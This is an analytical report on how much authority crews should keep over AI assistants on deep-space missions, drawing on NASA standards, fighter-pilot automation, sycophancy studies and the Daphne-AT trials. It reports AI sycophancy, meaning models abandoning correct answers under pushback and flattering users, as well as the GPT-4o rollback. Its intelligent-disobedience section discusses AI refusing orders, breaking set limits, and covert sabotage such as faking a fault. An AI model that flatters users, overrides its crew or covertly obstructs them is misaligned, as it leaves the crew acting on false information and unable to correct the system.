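The human-rating requirements also guard against human error. A spacecraft must survive at least one accidental action by an operator, including anyone in mission control, without a catastrophe, even if one of its systems has already failed. An override button that could shut off the oxygen if someone bumped it with an elbow would fail this test. The designer might add a cover or a confirmation step, but each extra step would slow down a deliberate override.

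Launch is the clearest case in which NASA wants a machine to act first. Anderson lists launch decisions among those that need human oversight, but a failing rocket can leave too little time for anyone to decide. NASA cites two Soyuz crews who survived catastrophic rocket failures during ascent or on the launch pad because of the abort system. The general override requirement also covers automatic aborts, so a crew must be able to prevent one unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe.

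According to NASA's software engineering handbook, the functions that keep people alive must work without help from the crew or the ground, and designers should consider a crew that is absent or incapacitated. This is compatible with an override. Life support must keep working when nobody intervenes, but the crew must still be able to intervene.

NASA uses "autonomous" to mean independent of Earth. A spacecraft whose crew operated every pump by hand could therefore count as autonomous, so a call for autonomous deep-space systems is not necessarily a call for AI that acts without people.

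A NASA presentation on human-rating lists manual control among a small group of requirements that always generate the most disagreement. Some engineers would rather set a reliability target and let the designer decide how to meet it. NASA has maintained that it should still prescribe some features, because nobody can validate the reliability analysis. This reasoning applies even more strongly to AI, because even after thousands of failure-free trials, engineers could not be sure that the trials resembled the mission. A manual override gives some protection against whatever the trials missed.

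A Mars craft would also have to meet NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024), which covers missions beyond Earth orbit. An earlier revision clarified its requirement on autonomy. The human-rating standard also incorporates NASA's broader standard for people in space. NASA (2026) approved a new edition of its volume on human factors, habitability and environmental health in July, so designers with older copies need to check for changes.

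### How much time a leak allows

The hull puncture in Anderson's survey illustrates the risk of waiting for approval. Suppose a cabin holds 100 cubic metres of air at 101 kilopascals (kPa), about the pressure at sea level, and the crew wants to act before the pressure falls to 70 kPa. A healthy person can still think and work at 70 kPa, roughly the pressure on a 3,000-metre mountain, so this is a safety limit rather than the point of death.

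Air escaping into a vacuum reaches the speed of sound in the hole and cannot flow through it any faster, which engineers call choked flow. The leak rate then depends on the size of the hole and the pressure left in the cabin. If the temperature stays constant, the time available is:

t = V / (0.58 × c × A) × ln(p₀ / p₁)

Here V is the cabin's volume, A is the area of the hole, c is the speed of sound (about 343 metres a second), and p₀ and p₁ are the starting and final pressures. The factor 0.58 comes from the physics of air moving at the speed of sound. The results below are illustrative and assume a smooth round hole with no spare air flowing in from tanks. Air would escape more slowly through a ragged hole. The last column is a judgement about who could realistically decide.

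| Width of hole | Time to fall to 70 kPa | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | About 2 hours 40 minutes | The crew, with advice from Earth |
| 1 cm | About 40 minutes | The crew, after a search and a discussion |
| 2 cm | About 10 minutes | The crew, after a quick search |
| 3 cm | About 4 minutes 20 seconds | The crew, if the assistant proposes a hatch to close |
| 5 cm | About 95 seconds | A crew member who is awake and close to a display |
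| 10 cm | About 24 seconds | Probably only software |

The time available falls with the square of the hole's width, so a hole five times as wide leaves a twenty-fifth of the time. Even a 1 cm hole leaves too little time for a reply from Earth, which could take 44 minutes. With a 5 cm hole, the pressure would fall to about 90 kPa during a 30-second wait for somebody's approval, and to about 80 kPa during a one-minute wait.

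The respondent who asked for a comment box beside each survey question had this kind of difference in mind. They would accept a higher risk of failure in docking, life support or any other task if a person could catch the AI's error in time.

This rule works well for a 1 cm hole. An assistant that suggests closing the wrong hatch does little harm, because the crew has time to check the pressure in each compartment. With a 5 cm hole, nobody may have time to correct the assistant, so it would need to be much more reliable under the respondent's rule. But that is also when the crew most needs the assistant to act by itself. Agencies can't resolve this conflict just by requiring human approval, because people can die from a slow human decision as well as from a wrong automatic one.

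One compromise is a countdown. The assistant could announce that it will close the laboratory hatch in ten seconds unless somebody presses stop. If nobody responds, the hatch closes, whereas under an approval rule it would stay open. A 5 cm hole would lower the pressure by about 4 kPa during the countdown. The delay would also give anyone in the laboratory a chance to get out and give the software time to check that several sensors show the same fall, which makes a false alarm less likely.

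The override has to come quickly, though. Suppose the laboratory holds half the cabin's air. After the hatch closes, a 5 cm hole would lower the pressure there by another 10 kPa in about 14 seconds. On a hatch of half a square metre, that difference produces 5,000 newtons of force, about the weight of half a tonne. If the hatch opened away from the laboratory, nobody could pull it open against that force. The crew would lose the ability to reverse the software's decision to close the hatch before they could find out who was missing.

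### A system that takes control from the pilot

Fighter pilots already fly with a system that takes control when there is no time to ask them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors an aircraft's position relative to the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and Li report that it entered service on American F-16s in 2014, after more than three decades of research, and had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft by 2023.

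Requiring the pilot to approve the system's intervention would defeat its purpose. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain until he passes out and cannot approve anything. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* explains that the system briefly corrects the flight path in such cases. A conscious pilot who has misjudged his height also cannot be relied on to approve the correction, because he does not know he needs it.

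Engineers can limit an AI system by pairing a complicated controller that they cannot fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simple monitor that steps in to prevent disaster. Auto GCAS is this kind of monitor, but in an F-16 the controller is the pilot. Hobbs and Li note that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and that its engineers know exactly how it works.

The system's designers ranked its goals as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them away from the ground would spoil their mission or even put them in danger. The system therefore waits until after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up, so a pilot who is awake and paying attention will normally have acted already.

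Unnecessary takeovers, called nuisance activations, matter because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a pilot would otherwise hit the ground on one flight in 10,000, and the system takes over by mistake on one in 1,000. Although the system would act correctly on about 99.9% of flights, it would take control by mistake ten times for each time it was needed, and pilots would learn to see it as a nuisance. An AI system that sealed hatches would face the same problem, because most crews would never have a serious leak.

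### What the pilots thought

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from an Australian society of air safety investigators, describes how pilots fiercely resisted the system at first, despite its potential to save lives. The slides also cover a Black Hawk helicopter accident that killed seven Marines and four National Guardsmen, and raise the question of why there was reluctance to use automation.

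*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises surveys and interviews that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners conducted with F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018.

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust in the system | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Varied widely, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
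| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high among all pilots | About 34% |

Lyons does not define the activation rate. It is probably the share of pilots who had experienced an activation, since he says their direct experience was growing.

In the first year of Auto-GCAS, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain. Some units flew with it switched off, and some turned it off for formation flying. Pilots got over the errors more easily when engineers could explain what had caused each one. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed pilots during that first year about how they had formed their opinions, including how other people's stories had influenced them.

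Stories of rescues spread through the squadrons. The system's first credited save was an F-16 over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Lyons identifies the later save of a student pilot as the tipping point. A video of it let pilots watch the system do what its designers had promised in an aircraft like their own, and by the third year the recording was "kind of legendary".

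The saves were only part of the reason for the change. Pilots also liked the chevrons, display markers that showed when an automatic recovery was approaching, because they made the system predictable. A related function let pilots practise starting a recovery manoeuvre themselves, so they were familiar with the movement before the system imposed it on them. A spacecraft crew could do something similar by ordering its assistant to seal hatches during drills.

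Nuisance activations still worried pilots, and their concern grew in the second year even as their overall trust increased. By the third year, engineers had a fix on the way. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who expected that pilots would probably turn the system off if it made a single mistake. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* reports that, before the system entered service, test pilots had also cared about false activations. They wanted recovery manoeuvres that resembled what they would have done themselves, much as air traffic controllers preferred advice in their own style.

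The trend is encouraging, but Lyons gives no numerical trust scores, and the samples shrank each year. Pilots who disliked the system may have been less willing to take part later, although the saves and better training more likely explain most of the change. Stories of rescues can also inflate trust. A dramatic video shows that the system worked once, but flight records are needed to establish how often it failed or took over needlessly.

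The pilots' experience weakens the case for requiring approval every time, but it supports the other two demands. Auto GCAS has one narrow job, performs one simple manoeuvre and hands back control within seconds. Pilots did not approve each recovery, but they could override the system by switching it off. They also agreed with its goal of avoiding a crash, whereas a crew may well disagree with an AI system about whether to ration food or turn back. Auto GCAS's success in preventing collisions is therefore a poor argument for letting AI make those decisions.

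A mistaken recovery is also usually less dangerous than a mistaken hatch closure, because pulling away from the ground is unlikely to kill the pilot. Spacecraft designers would need stronger evidence before they let software seal off a compartment. They could start with actions that are fast, valuable and easy to undo, such as increasing the flow of oxygen.

### Rank, trust and blame

Human authority depends on how people see an AI system as well as on what it is allowed to do. In a cockpit or command post, everybody knows who outranks whom. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Gall and Stanton (2024) tested the effects of giving the AI a rank too.

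Thirty-one adults played a game in which they guided aircraft past a danger zone while an AI teammate recommended routes. They could accept, reject or ignore each recommendation, or steer the aircraft themselves. Every participant had a two-star rank, and the teammate had one star (a subordinate), two (an equal) or three (a superior). Each teammate had either a human-like or a machine-like picture, and the human-like ones also greeted participants aloud. Each participant completed 24 short missions, four with each of the six teammates.

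Participants accepted only about a fifth of the recommendations. All six teammates had the same error rates, so none deserved more trust than another. But the odds that participants accepted a recommendation were 1.56 times as high with a low-ranking teammate as with a high-ranking one. For example, if people accept 20% of a high-ranking teammate's recommendations, they would accept about 28% of a low-ranking teammate's. The odds were about a third lower with machine-like teammates than with human-like ones.

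After each mission, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much their teammate was to blame for problems. They blamed high-ranking human-like teammates 0.62 points more than low-ranking ones, and the difference rose to 0.92 points in hard missions. One person explained that they had "expected more from 3-star agents". Rank did not have this effect on blame for machine-like teammates.

The evidence is too weak to justify an agency giving its AI crew member a friendly face and a junior rank. Gall and Stanton checked whether participants saw the three-star teammates as leaders and the one-star teammates as followers, and found no significant difference. They therefore advise caution about every result that involves rank. The participants were members of the public recruited on Facebook, not soldiers or astronauts, for whom rank has real consequences. The trust analysis used more than 8,000 responses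 from the same 31 people. If the analysis treated those responses as independent, the results look more certain than they are.

Even if the finding were solid, it would not make a junior rank desirable. If a rank makes people trust an AI system more without making it more accurate, the extra trust is badly calibrated. People who see the AI as a subordinate may also accept more of the blame for its errors. This fits the principle that humans are accountable, but investigators could overlook a design fault because the astronaut has already blamed herself. The crew would learn more about the AI's authority from a plain label, such as "advises only" or "may close valves", than from rank insignia.

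### What AI developers' rules add

If a spacecraft's assistant is a language model, its developer will have trained it to treat human instructions in a particular way before the space agency receives it. Two developers have published detailed accounts of the behaviour they intend. These accounts do not guarantee that behaviour, so an agency would still have to test whether a model follows them and use separate software or hardware to enforce the most important limits.

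The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts most weight on the ability to override. Under it, Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. This has very high priority during the current stage of AI development because training is imperfect and people cannot yet verify whether a model's values and judgement are good enough to trust without such a check. NASA defends prescribed safety features on similar grounds. Claude may still refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it.

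The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that an AI agent working with a lot of independence should agree with its user on what it may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. They also say that the agent should not widen this scope by itself, and that the agreement should include a timer or other means of ending the work unless a person renews it.

The two companies' rules differ from the astronauts' wishes about whose instructions should take priority. Both companies generally give their own rules the most authority, followed by the organisation that deploys the model and then the person using it. On a spacecraft, the space agency would deploy the model and the crew would use it. The respondent who wanted the crew to control every system would presumably object to a model that put mission control's instructions above the commander's. An agency could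 solve this by instructing the model to defer to the commander in specified situations, such as an emergency or a loss of contact with Earth.

OpenAI's timer would need similar care. It suits an agent that searches old maintenance records, since the worst outcome is an unfinished search. But an agent that regulates oxygen must keep working even if the whole crew is unconscious, as NASA's handbook requires. If its permission expired, it would have to hand control to a simple backup that keeps the air breathable until somebody wakes up.

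## When an AI should disagree with the crew

A crew with full authority over an AI system can still use it to carry out a bad decision. Deference means leaving the final decision to the responsible humans, but the system can still disagree before they make it. One respondent to Anderson's survey wanted the AI to learn their strengths from their CV and a set of questions, then point out their "intellectual and operational blind spots" before they made decisions. The AI would also show them where their expertise didn't apply to a problem in another field. For example, an engineer treating a sick crewmate might assume the fever is the fault, bring it down and stop looking for the infection.

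Another respondent would not trust AI "over the experience of my crew". The two wishes are compatible, because an assistant can give its opinion and leave the decision to the crew.

### What airlines teach about speaking up

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, and 583 people died. The captain of the KLM aircraft was the airline's chief flying instructor, according to a summary of the Ministerio de Fomento's *Final Report Collision between B747 KLM and B747 PAN AM* (1978).

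Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation (1978), in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash*, concluded that the captain's actions were the fundamental cause of the crash. He took off without clearance, did not obey the tower's instruction to stand by, and did not stop when the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway. Several things may have contributed. He was close to his duty-hour limit, low cloud kept changing the visibility, and two radio messages overlapped, causing about three seconds of whistling.

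The flight engineer, whom NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes* identifies as Willem Schreuder, asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. When the captain asked what he had said, Schreuder repeated the question, and the captain answered with an emphatic yes. The aircraft collided about 13 seconds later. Schreuder had noticed the danger, but he raised it as a question and did not press it after his superior answered.

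Airlines now train crews in crew resource management (CRM), which means making good use of all the people, equipment and information available. The FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), guidance that the FAA still lists as active, includes training in inquiry, advocacy and assertion. Crew members should speak up "with appropriate persistence until there is some clear resolution". The guidance doesn't prescribe the words, but at Tenerife an engineer could have escalated his concern like this:

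1. Inquiry: "Is the Pan Am off the runway?"
2. Advocacy: "They said they would report when clear, and I haven't heard them do it. We should ask the tower."
3. Assertion: "We don't know that the runway is clear. Stop the take-off."

Captains practise being challenged, and the FAA wants pilots' manuals to include a promise that nobody will be penalised for appropriate questioning. Crews rehearse together in simulated flights and review recordings of how they behaved. Their old attitudes tend to return without repeated practice.

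Speaking up achieves little if nobody listens. The Flight Safety Foundation (1997) describes a 1993 crash of an FAA aircraft, which killed all three crew members. Investigators found that the pilot had a history of not acknowledging problems that his second-in-command raised, and that the FAA's flying operation had no CRM programme.

An AI system has no career to protect, so engineers could program it to take all three steps whoever is in command. But software can repeat itself forever, so they would have to define a "clear resolution". One definition is that the commander has heard the concern, responded to the evidence for it and made a decision. The assistant would then log its objection and raise it again only if something changed. By this standard, the KLM captain's "yes" would not have been a clear resolution, because it did not address what the engineer had heard.

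### How often an objection is right

Suppose a crew makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Its AI assistant catches 70% of the errors and wrongly objects to 5% of the 900 sound decisions. It therefore raises 115 objections, of which 70 (61%) are justified and 45 are mistaken. It also misses 30 errors, so the crew shouldn't take the lack of an objection as approval, since about 3.4% of the 885 decisions the assistant lets pass are wrong.

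The share of objections that are justified is:

share = c × e / (c × e + f × (1 − e))

Here e is the share of the crew's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those errors the assistant catches, and f is the share of sound decisions it objects to. The table keeps c at 70% and varies e and f.

| Wrong decisions in 1,000 | Sound decisions it objects to | Justified objections | Mistaken objections | Share justified |
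|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 100 | 20% | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 7 | About 50 | 12% |
| 10 | 20% | 7 | 198 | 3% |

A more careful crew has more reason to ignore the same assistant. When the crew makes only ten errors, about seven out of eight objections are mistaken, even if the assistant objects to 5% of sound decisions. If each objection takes five minutes to check, the crew spends about 40 minutes for every error it catches, compared with eight minutes when it makes 100 errors. The crew would probably start dismissing objections unread, including the seven that are correct. At least half of the objections would be justified only if the assistant objected to no more than about 0.7% of this crew's sound decisions.

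Giving way to every objection could be worse. If abandoning a sound decision always led to a wrong one, the crew that made 100 errors would make 75, but the crew that made ten would make more than 50. An objection should therefore lead the crew to check their plan rather than change it, and the assistant should give them something specific to check.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, notes that people can find a robot's interruptions intrusive or distracting, particularly if they are frequent or badly timed. Designers could save interruptions for actions that need human approval, and have the assistant put less serious doubts in a daily summary.

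### Whether AI models hold their ground

A justified objection is useless if the assistant withdraws it as soon as somebody disagrees, and sycophancy makes this likely. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). It made little difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions in which models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

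Models also give way to bad arguments even without social pressure. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. The seven models tested abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by about seven percentage points on average.

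The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the models might do better if they could work through the argument first. Results varied with model size within the Qwen family, where the smallest model gave way 64.3% of the time, so an agency would need to test the exact model it planned to fly.

Sometimes the crew is right and the assistant should back down. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the two models dropped about 42% of their right answers under pushback but corrected only 12% to 14% of their wrong ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that this gap shrinks as models grow, and the two rates are about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

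If a crew challenged every answer, the challenges would do more harm than good even if the assistant changed right and wrong answers at the same rate. An assistant that gets 90 of 100 answers right and changes 20% of each kind when challenged would lose 18 right answers and correct at most two wrong ones. A crew therefore has to limit its challenges to answers it has reason to doubt.

How the crew objects also matters. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled tests on 11 leading models. The models' rankings when the user asserted the opposite answer were almost unrelated to their rankings when the user only questioned the answer. An assistant that keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure it's the valve?" might still give in when told "No, it's the fan".

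### Why people reward agreement

People often tell researchers they value truthfulness in AI, but they can rate a more truthful assistant lower after using it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: objective, default, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic. All four scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test with no pressure from a user. On a separate test in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

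Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. It also scored 3.73 out of 5 for trust, against 4.26 for the default. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default on any of these ratings.

These participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers, because the accuracy test was separate from the conversations. The instructions changed both the model's tone and how often it agreed, so participants may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed rather than the fact that it did. If so, designers could improve the model's tone without making it agree more often.

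*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines AI advice about personal conflicts. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Four people who share a cabin for two years need to be able to repair their relationships after a conflict, so their assistant shouldn't privately take each person's side.

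People's preference for agreement has limits. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three AI systems and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, but the rest preferred a neutral or challenging one. People who chose the sycophantic system tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the kind of ratings developers use in training and found only a slight average preference for answers that validate the user. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

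A friendly character may make an AI crew member more sycophantic. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), nine of 13 models became more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters. This is another argument for the neutral assistant that some spaceflight experts wanted.

The respondent who asked about blind spots also mentioned that OpenAI had recently rolled back a model because of how it interacted with users, and warned that such a problem could be disastrous on a long mission. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, led the model to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

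Several changes had probably combined to cause this. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The update did well in the other tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy. A space agency that chose its assistant by crew satisfaction alone could make the same mistake and would have less chance of correcting it after launch.

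### Intelligent disobedience

Some researchers want AI systems to be able to refuse a harmful order as well as object to it. They call this intelligent disobedience, a term from guide dog training. A guide dog normally obeys, but it will refuse to step into the road if a car is coming.

Mirsky describes five steps a system needs to go through. Suppose a commander orders an assistant to pump the air out of an airlock so an astronaut can begin a spacewalk.

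1. The assistant has a standing goal, which is to keep the crew alive.
2. It identifies the commander's immediate goal of starting the spacewalk.
3. It works out the plan, which is to empty the airlock now.
4. It checks the plan against both goals and finds a sensor reading that suggests the astronaut's glove is not sealed.
5. It mediates by asking for a check of the glove, proposing a delay or, if necessary, refusing to start the pumps.

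A guide dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle briefly takes control, which Mirsky treats as a higher level of disobedience than refusing to move. A system at a still higher level might break the limits people have set for it, like a warehouse robot that leaves its permitted area to carry explosives away from a fire. At the top level, a system would reject its whole mission. Mirsky says disobedience at the highest levels is not common in current systems.

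The case for letting an AI refuse orders is that it may detect a danger that the person giving the order cannot see. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) points out that some orders cause harm that nobody could have foreseen when the orders were given. This is a particular risk on a Mars mission, where a command from Earth to restart a pump could be 22 minutes old when it arrives. If an astronaut had her hands inside the pump by then, few people would want the AI to obey.

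But the assistant may be wrong. The glove sensor could be faulty, and the commander could be sending the astronaut out to rescue an injured crewmate. With the careful crew in the earlier example, an assistant that refused every order it objected to would block about 50 sound decisions to stop seven bad ones. The injured crewmate could die if the assistant refused by mistake, whereas a mistaken objection would delay the rescue by only a few minutes.

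Mirsky also warns that somebody could get around a system's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey. The crew may trust the system less when a refusal seems wrong to them, even if it turns out well, and it becomes harder to say who is responsible for the result. Mirsky therefore proposes starting with systems whose goals fully match those of their human teammates, giving them clearly defined limits and leaving ultimate control with their human designers. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), which models the problem as a game between a human leader and a follower that may disobey, adds that the follower must be able to judge what the human intends and knows.

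Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that letting machines refuse is pointless unless the machines can give considered reasons. They accept that machines are sometimes wrong and that people should be able to override some refusals, but not all. Most of Anderson's respondents would presumably object to any refusal that people can't override.

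A middle position is to let the assistant refuse to take part without letting it obstruct the crew. It would decline to start the airlock pumps and tell everyone why, but the crew could still open a valve by hand. A guide dog that stops at the kerb does much the same, since its handler can still let go of the harness and walk. Anthropic's rules for Claude similarly distinguish refusal from sabotage.

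The arrangement works only if the crew can do the job without the assistant. If the airlock has no manual valve, the assistant's refusal to open it is a veto. The assistant should refuse before a procedure begins, because abandoning one halfway could be more dangerous than finishing it or never starting. Refusing one order must not interrupt its other work, such as circulating the air. It must also refuse openly. If it worked slowly on purpose or pretended that a pump had failed, the crew would try to repair a fault that did not exist.

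A crew that can always overrule the AI can make a fatal mistake, so people may prefer to block a few actions entirely. For example, a lock could keep the airlock's outer door shut while the inner one is open. If the crew and the agency agree on such a block before launch, the system that enforces it is carrying out a human decision, even if the commander later wants to open the door.

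## What happened when crews worked with AI assistants

Most of the people surveyed were judging an AI assistant they had never used, but a few research teams have tested assistants with people in simulated spacecraft. The main example is Daphne-AT, a program that engineers at Texas A&M University have been developing since 2018. It helps a crew deal with life-support faults when mission control is too far away to answer in time.

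### How Daphne-AT handles a fault

Daphne-AT works in three steps.

1. Detection: it receives a live stream of readings, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, and alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range.
2. Diagnosis: it compares the pattern of abnormal readings with the patterns that known faults produce, and proposes causes. For example, if carbon dioxide rises while oxygen falls, the device that removes carbon dioxide may have failed.
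3. Resolution: it shows the procedure for fixing the likely fault, and the crew carries it out.

The assistant relies on a knowledge graph with several hundred entries and links. In *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, Selva, Dutta and colleagues (2021) write that these cover the equipment, its faults and the repair procedures, and come mainly from procedures NASA already used in its simulated missions. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, said in This Week in Space's *More AI in Space* (2025) that the assistant answers questions mostly by searching this graph, which helps control hallucinations. Early versions understood only questions that fitted a set of templates, but the team has since added a language model to handle the conversation.

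The version of Daphne-AT in the first trials could not use the crew's own observations. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of readings that would fit either a clogged filter or a faulty sensor. An astronaut could find out which it was by looking at the filter, but she could not tell Daphne-AT what she found. The team therefore began work on a version that asks the crew to check and then updates its diagnosis.

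### The laboratory trial

*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, by Josan, Dutta and colleagues, describes a trial with 12 people, which followed a pilot study with five. The 12 participants were about 25 years old on average, and all had a background in science or engineering. Each tried to solve five faults with the assistant and five without it, using a virtual model of a NASA habitat.

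| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults solved, of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Mental workload | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness | 5.19 | 4.41 | 0.052 |

The average number of unsolved faults fell by about 60%, from 2.3 to 0.9. Participants also solved faults faster, according to Texas A&M Engineering. The improvement in situation awareness was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Workload and awareness were measured by questionnaire, and participants knew when they had the assistant, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. Expectations are less likely to explain why they solved more faults.

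### Why the advantage disappeared in HERA

The team then took Daphne-AT to the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four live in isolation for 45 days. Selva, Josan and colleagues describe the first of these missions in a 2022 update with the same title as the earlier report. Each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with the assistant and three without. The crew then worked together on six more complex faults, using the assistant for half of them.

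The update, which also covered the laboratory work, claimed that all results so far showed significant improvements. But in later results from HERA, Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long people took to solve faults, according to Texas A&M Engineering.

Selva thinks this was partly because the HERA participants had more training and experience, which would have left them with less to gain from being told how to make a repair. They were professionals, including engineers, pilots and nurses, while most of the laboratory participants were students. They also had 45 days to learn the software and the habitat, compared with about two hours in the laboratory.

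But the two trials also differed in the materials people had when Daphne-AT was switched off. In the laboratory they had a manual of about ten pages. In HERA they had a one-page emergency chart, based on those used in real space operations, which listed the signs of each fault next to its cause and the repair procedure. The chart therefore provided much of the same information as Daphne-AT. Selva suspects that for simple or familiar faults such a chart is good enough, and perhaps faster.

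The chart seems at least as good an explanation as training, because it shortens the search for a fault's cause. The HERA crews had both, so the trials cannot separate their effects. Researchers could test the chart's effect by giving it to some students and the manual to others. If students with the chart solved faults as quickly as students with Daphne-AT, the laboratory result would mostly reflect how inconvenient the manual was.

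The assistant may have saved time even though the difference was not significant. If the time saved varied between people with a standard deviation of five minutes, a trial with 16 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an average saving of about 3 minutes 45 seconds. It could easily miss a saving of one or two minutes, which would matter in a fast leak.

The trials provide little evidence for Selva's expectation that assistants like Daphne-AT will be most useful for complex or unknown faults, though it is plausible. The tested version recognised faults by their known patterns, so it would have been least useful for a fault nobody had seen before. The researchers made some scenarios harder by adding chains of failures and simultaneous failures, but they could not reproduce the danger because everybody in the habitat knew the air was safe.

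Speech also caused practical problems in HERA. Most of the spaceflight experts interviewed in Europe had liked it because it leaves the hands free, but Dutta and colleagues report that speech recognition worked much worse in the habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. The software confused words such as "two", "to" and "too", and the crew needed a way to start a conversation without touching anything while handling equipment. The team dropped the conversational interface for that series of missions.

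### Sixteen people or thirty-two

Accounts of the HERA trial differ on how many people took part. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 participants over four missions. Texas A&M Engineering mentions eight crews of four, which would be 32 people.

The most likely explanation is that Josan covered one campaign of missions and the university covered two. Space Center Houston's *HERA Groundlink* explains that each HERA campaign has four missions with four people each, which makes exactly 16 people. Selva told This Week in Space that his team had done two studies in HERA. A related NASA project on astronauts who plan their own schedules also ran in two campaigns, the sixth and seventh, according to slides by Marquez (2025). None of these sources directly confirms this explanation. If it is right, the trust scores come from only half of the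 people covered by the university's statement about solution times.

### What the trust scores mean

Josan measured trust with a questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 1998. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7. Some statements are positive, such as that the system is dependable or reliable, and others are negative, such as that it is deceptive or could cause harm. One is about how familiar the person is with the system.

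| Setting | People | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, alone | 12 | 30.67 | 2.83 |
| HERA, alone | 16 | 25.95 | 3.03 |
| HERA, in groups of four | 16 | 30.60 | 3.14 |

Josan gives the same scores in *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (2024), but neither abstract explains how she combined the 12 answers, so a score of 30.67 could mean anything from distrust to strong trust.

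A NASA experiment with the same questionnaire offers a useful comparison. Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, report an average score of 5.94 out of 7 for Playbook, a scheduling program. The positive statements averaged 5.40 and the negative ones 1.27. The questionnaire has seven positive statements, counting familiarity, and five negative ones. Reversing the negative average gives 8 − 1.27 = 6.73, and the overall average is then:

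(7 × 5.40 + 5 × 6.73) / 12 ≈ 5.95

This matches the published figure apart from rounding, so Marquez and colleagues evidently reversed the negative answers and averaged all 12. Josan's scores are far above 7, so she must have used another method. The table shows three possible methods and the score Playbook would have received under each.
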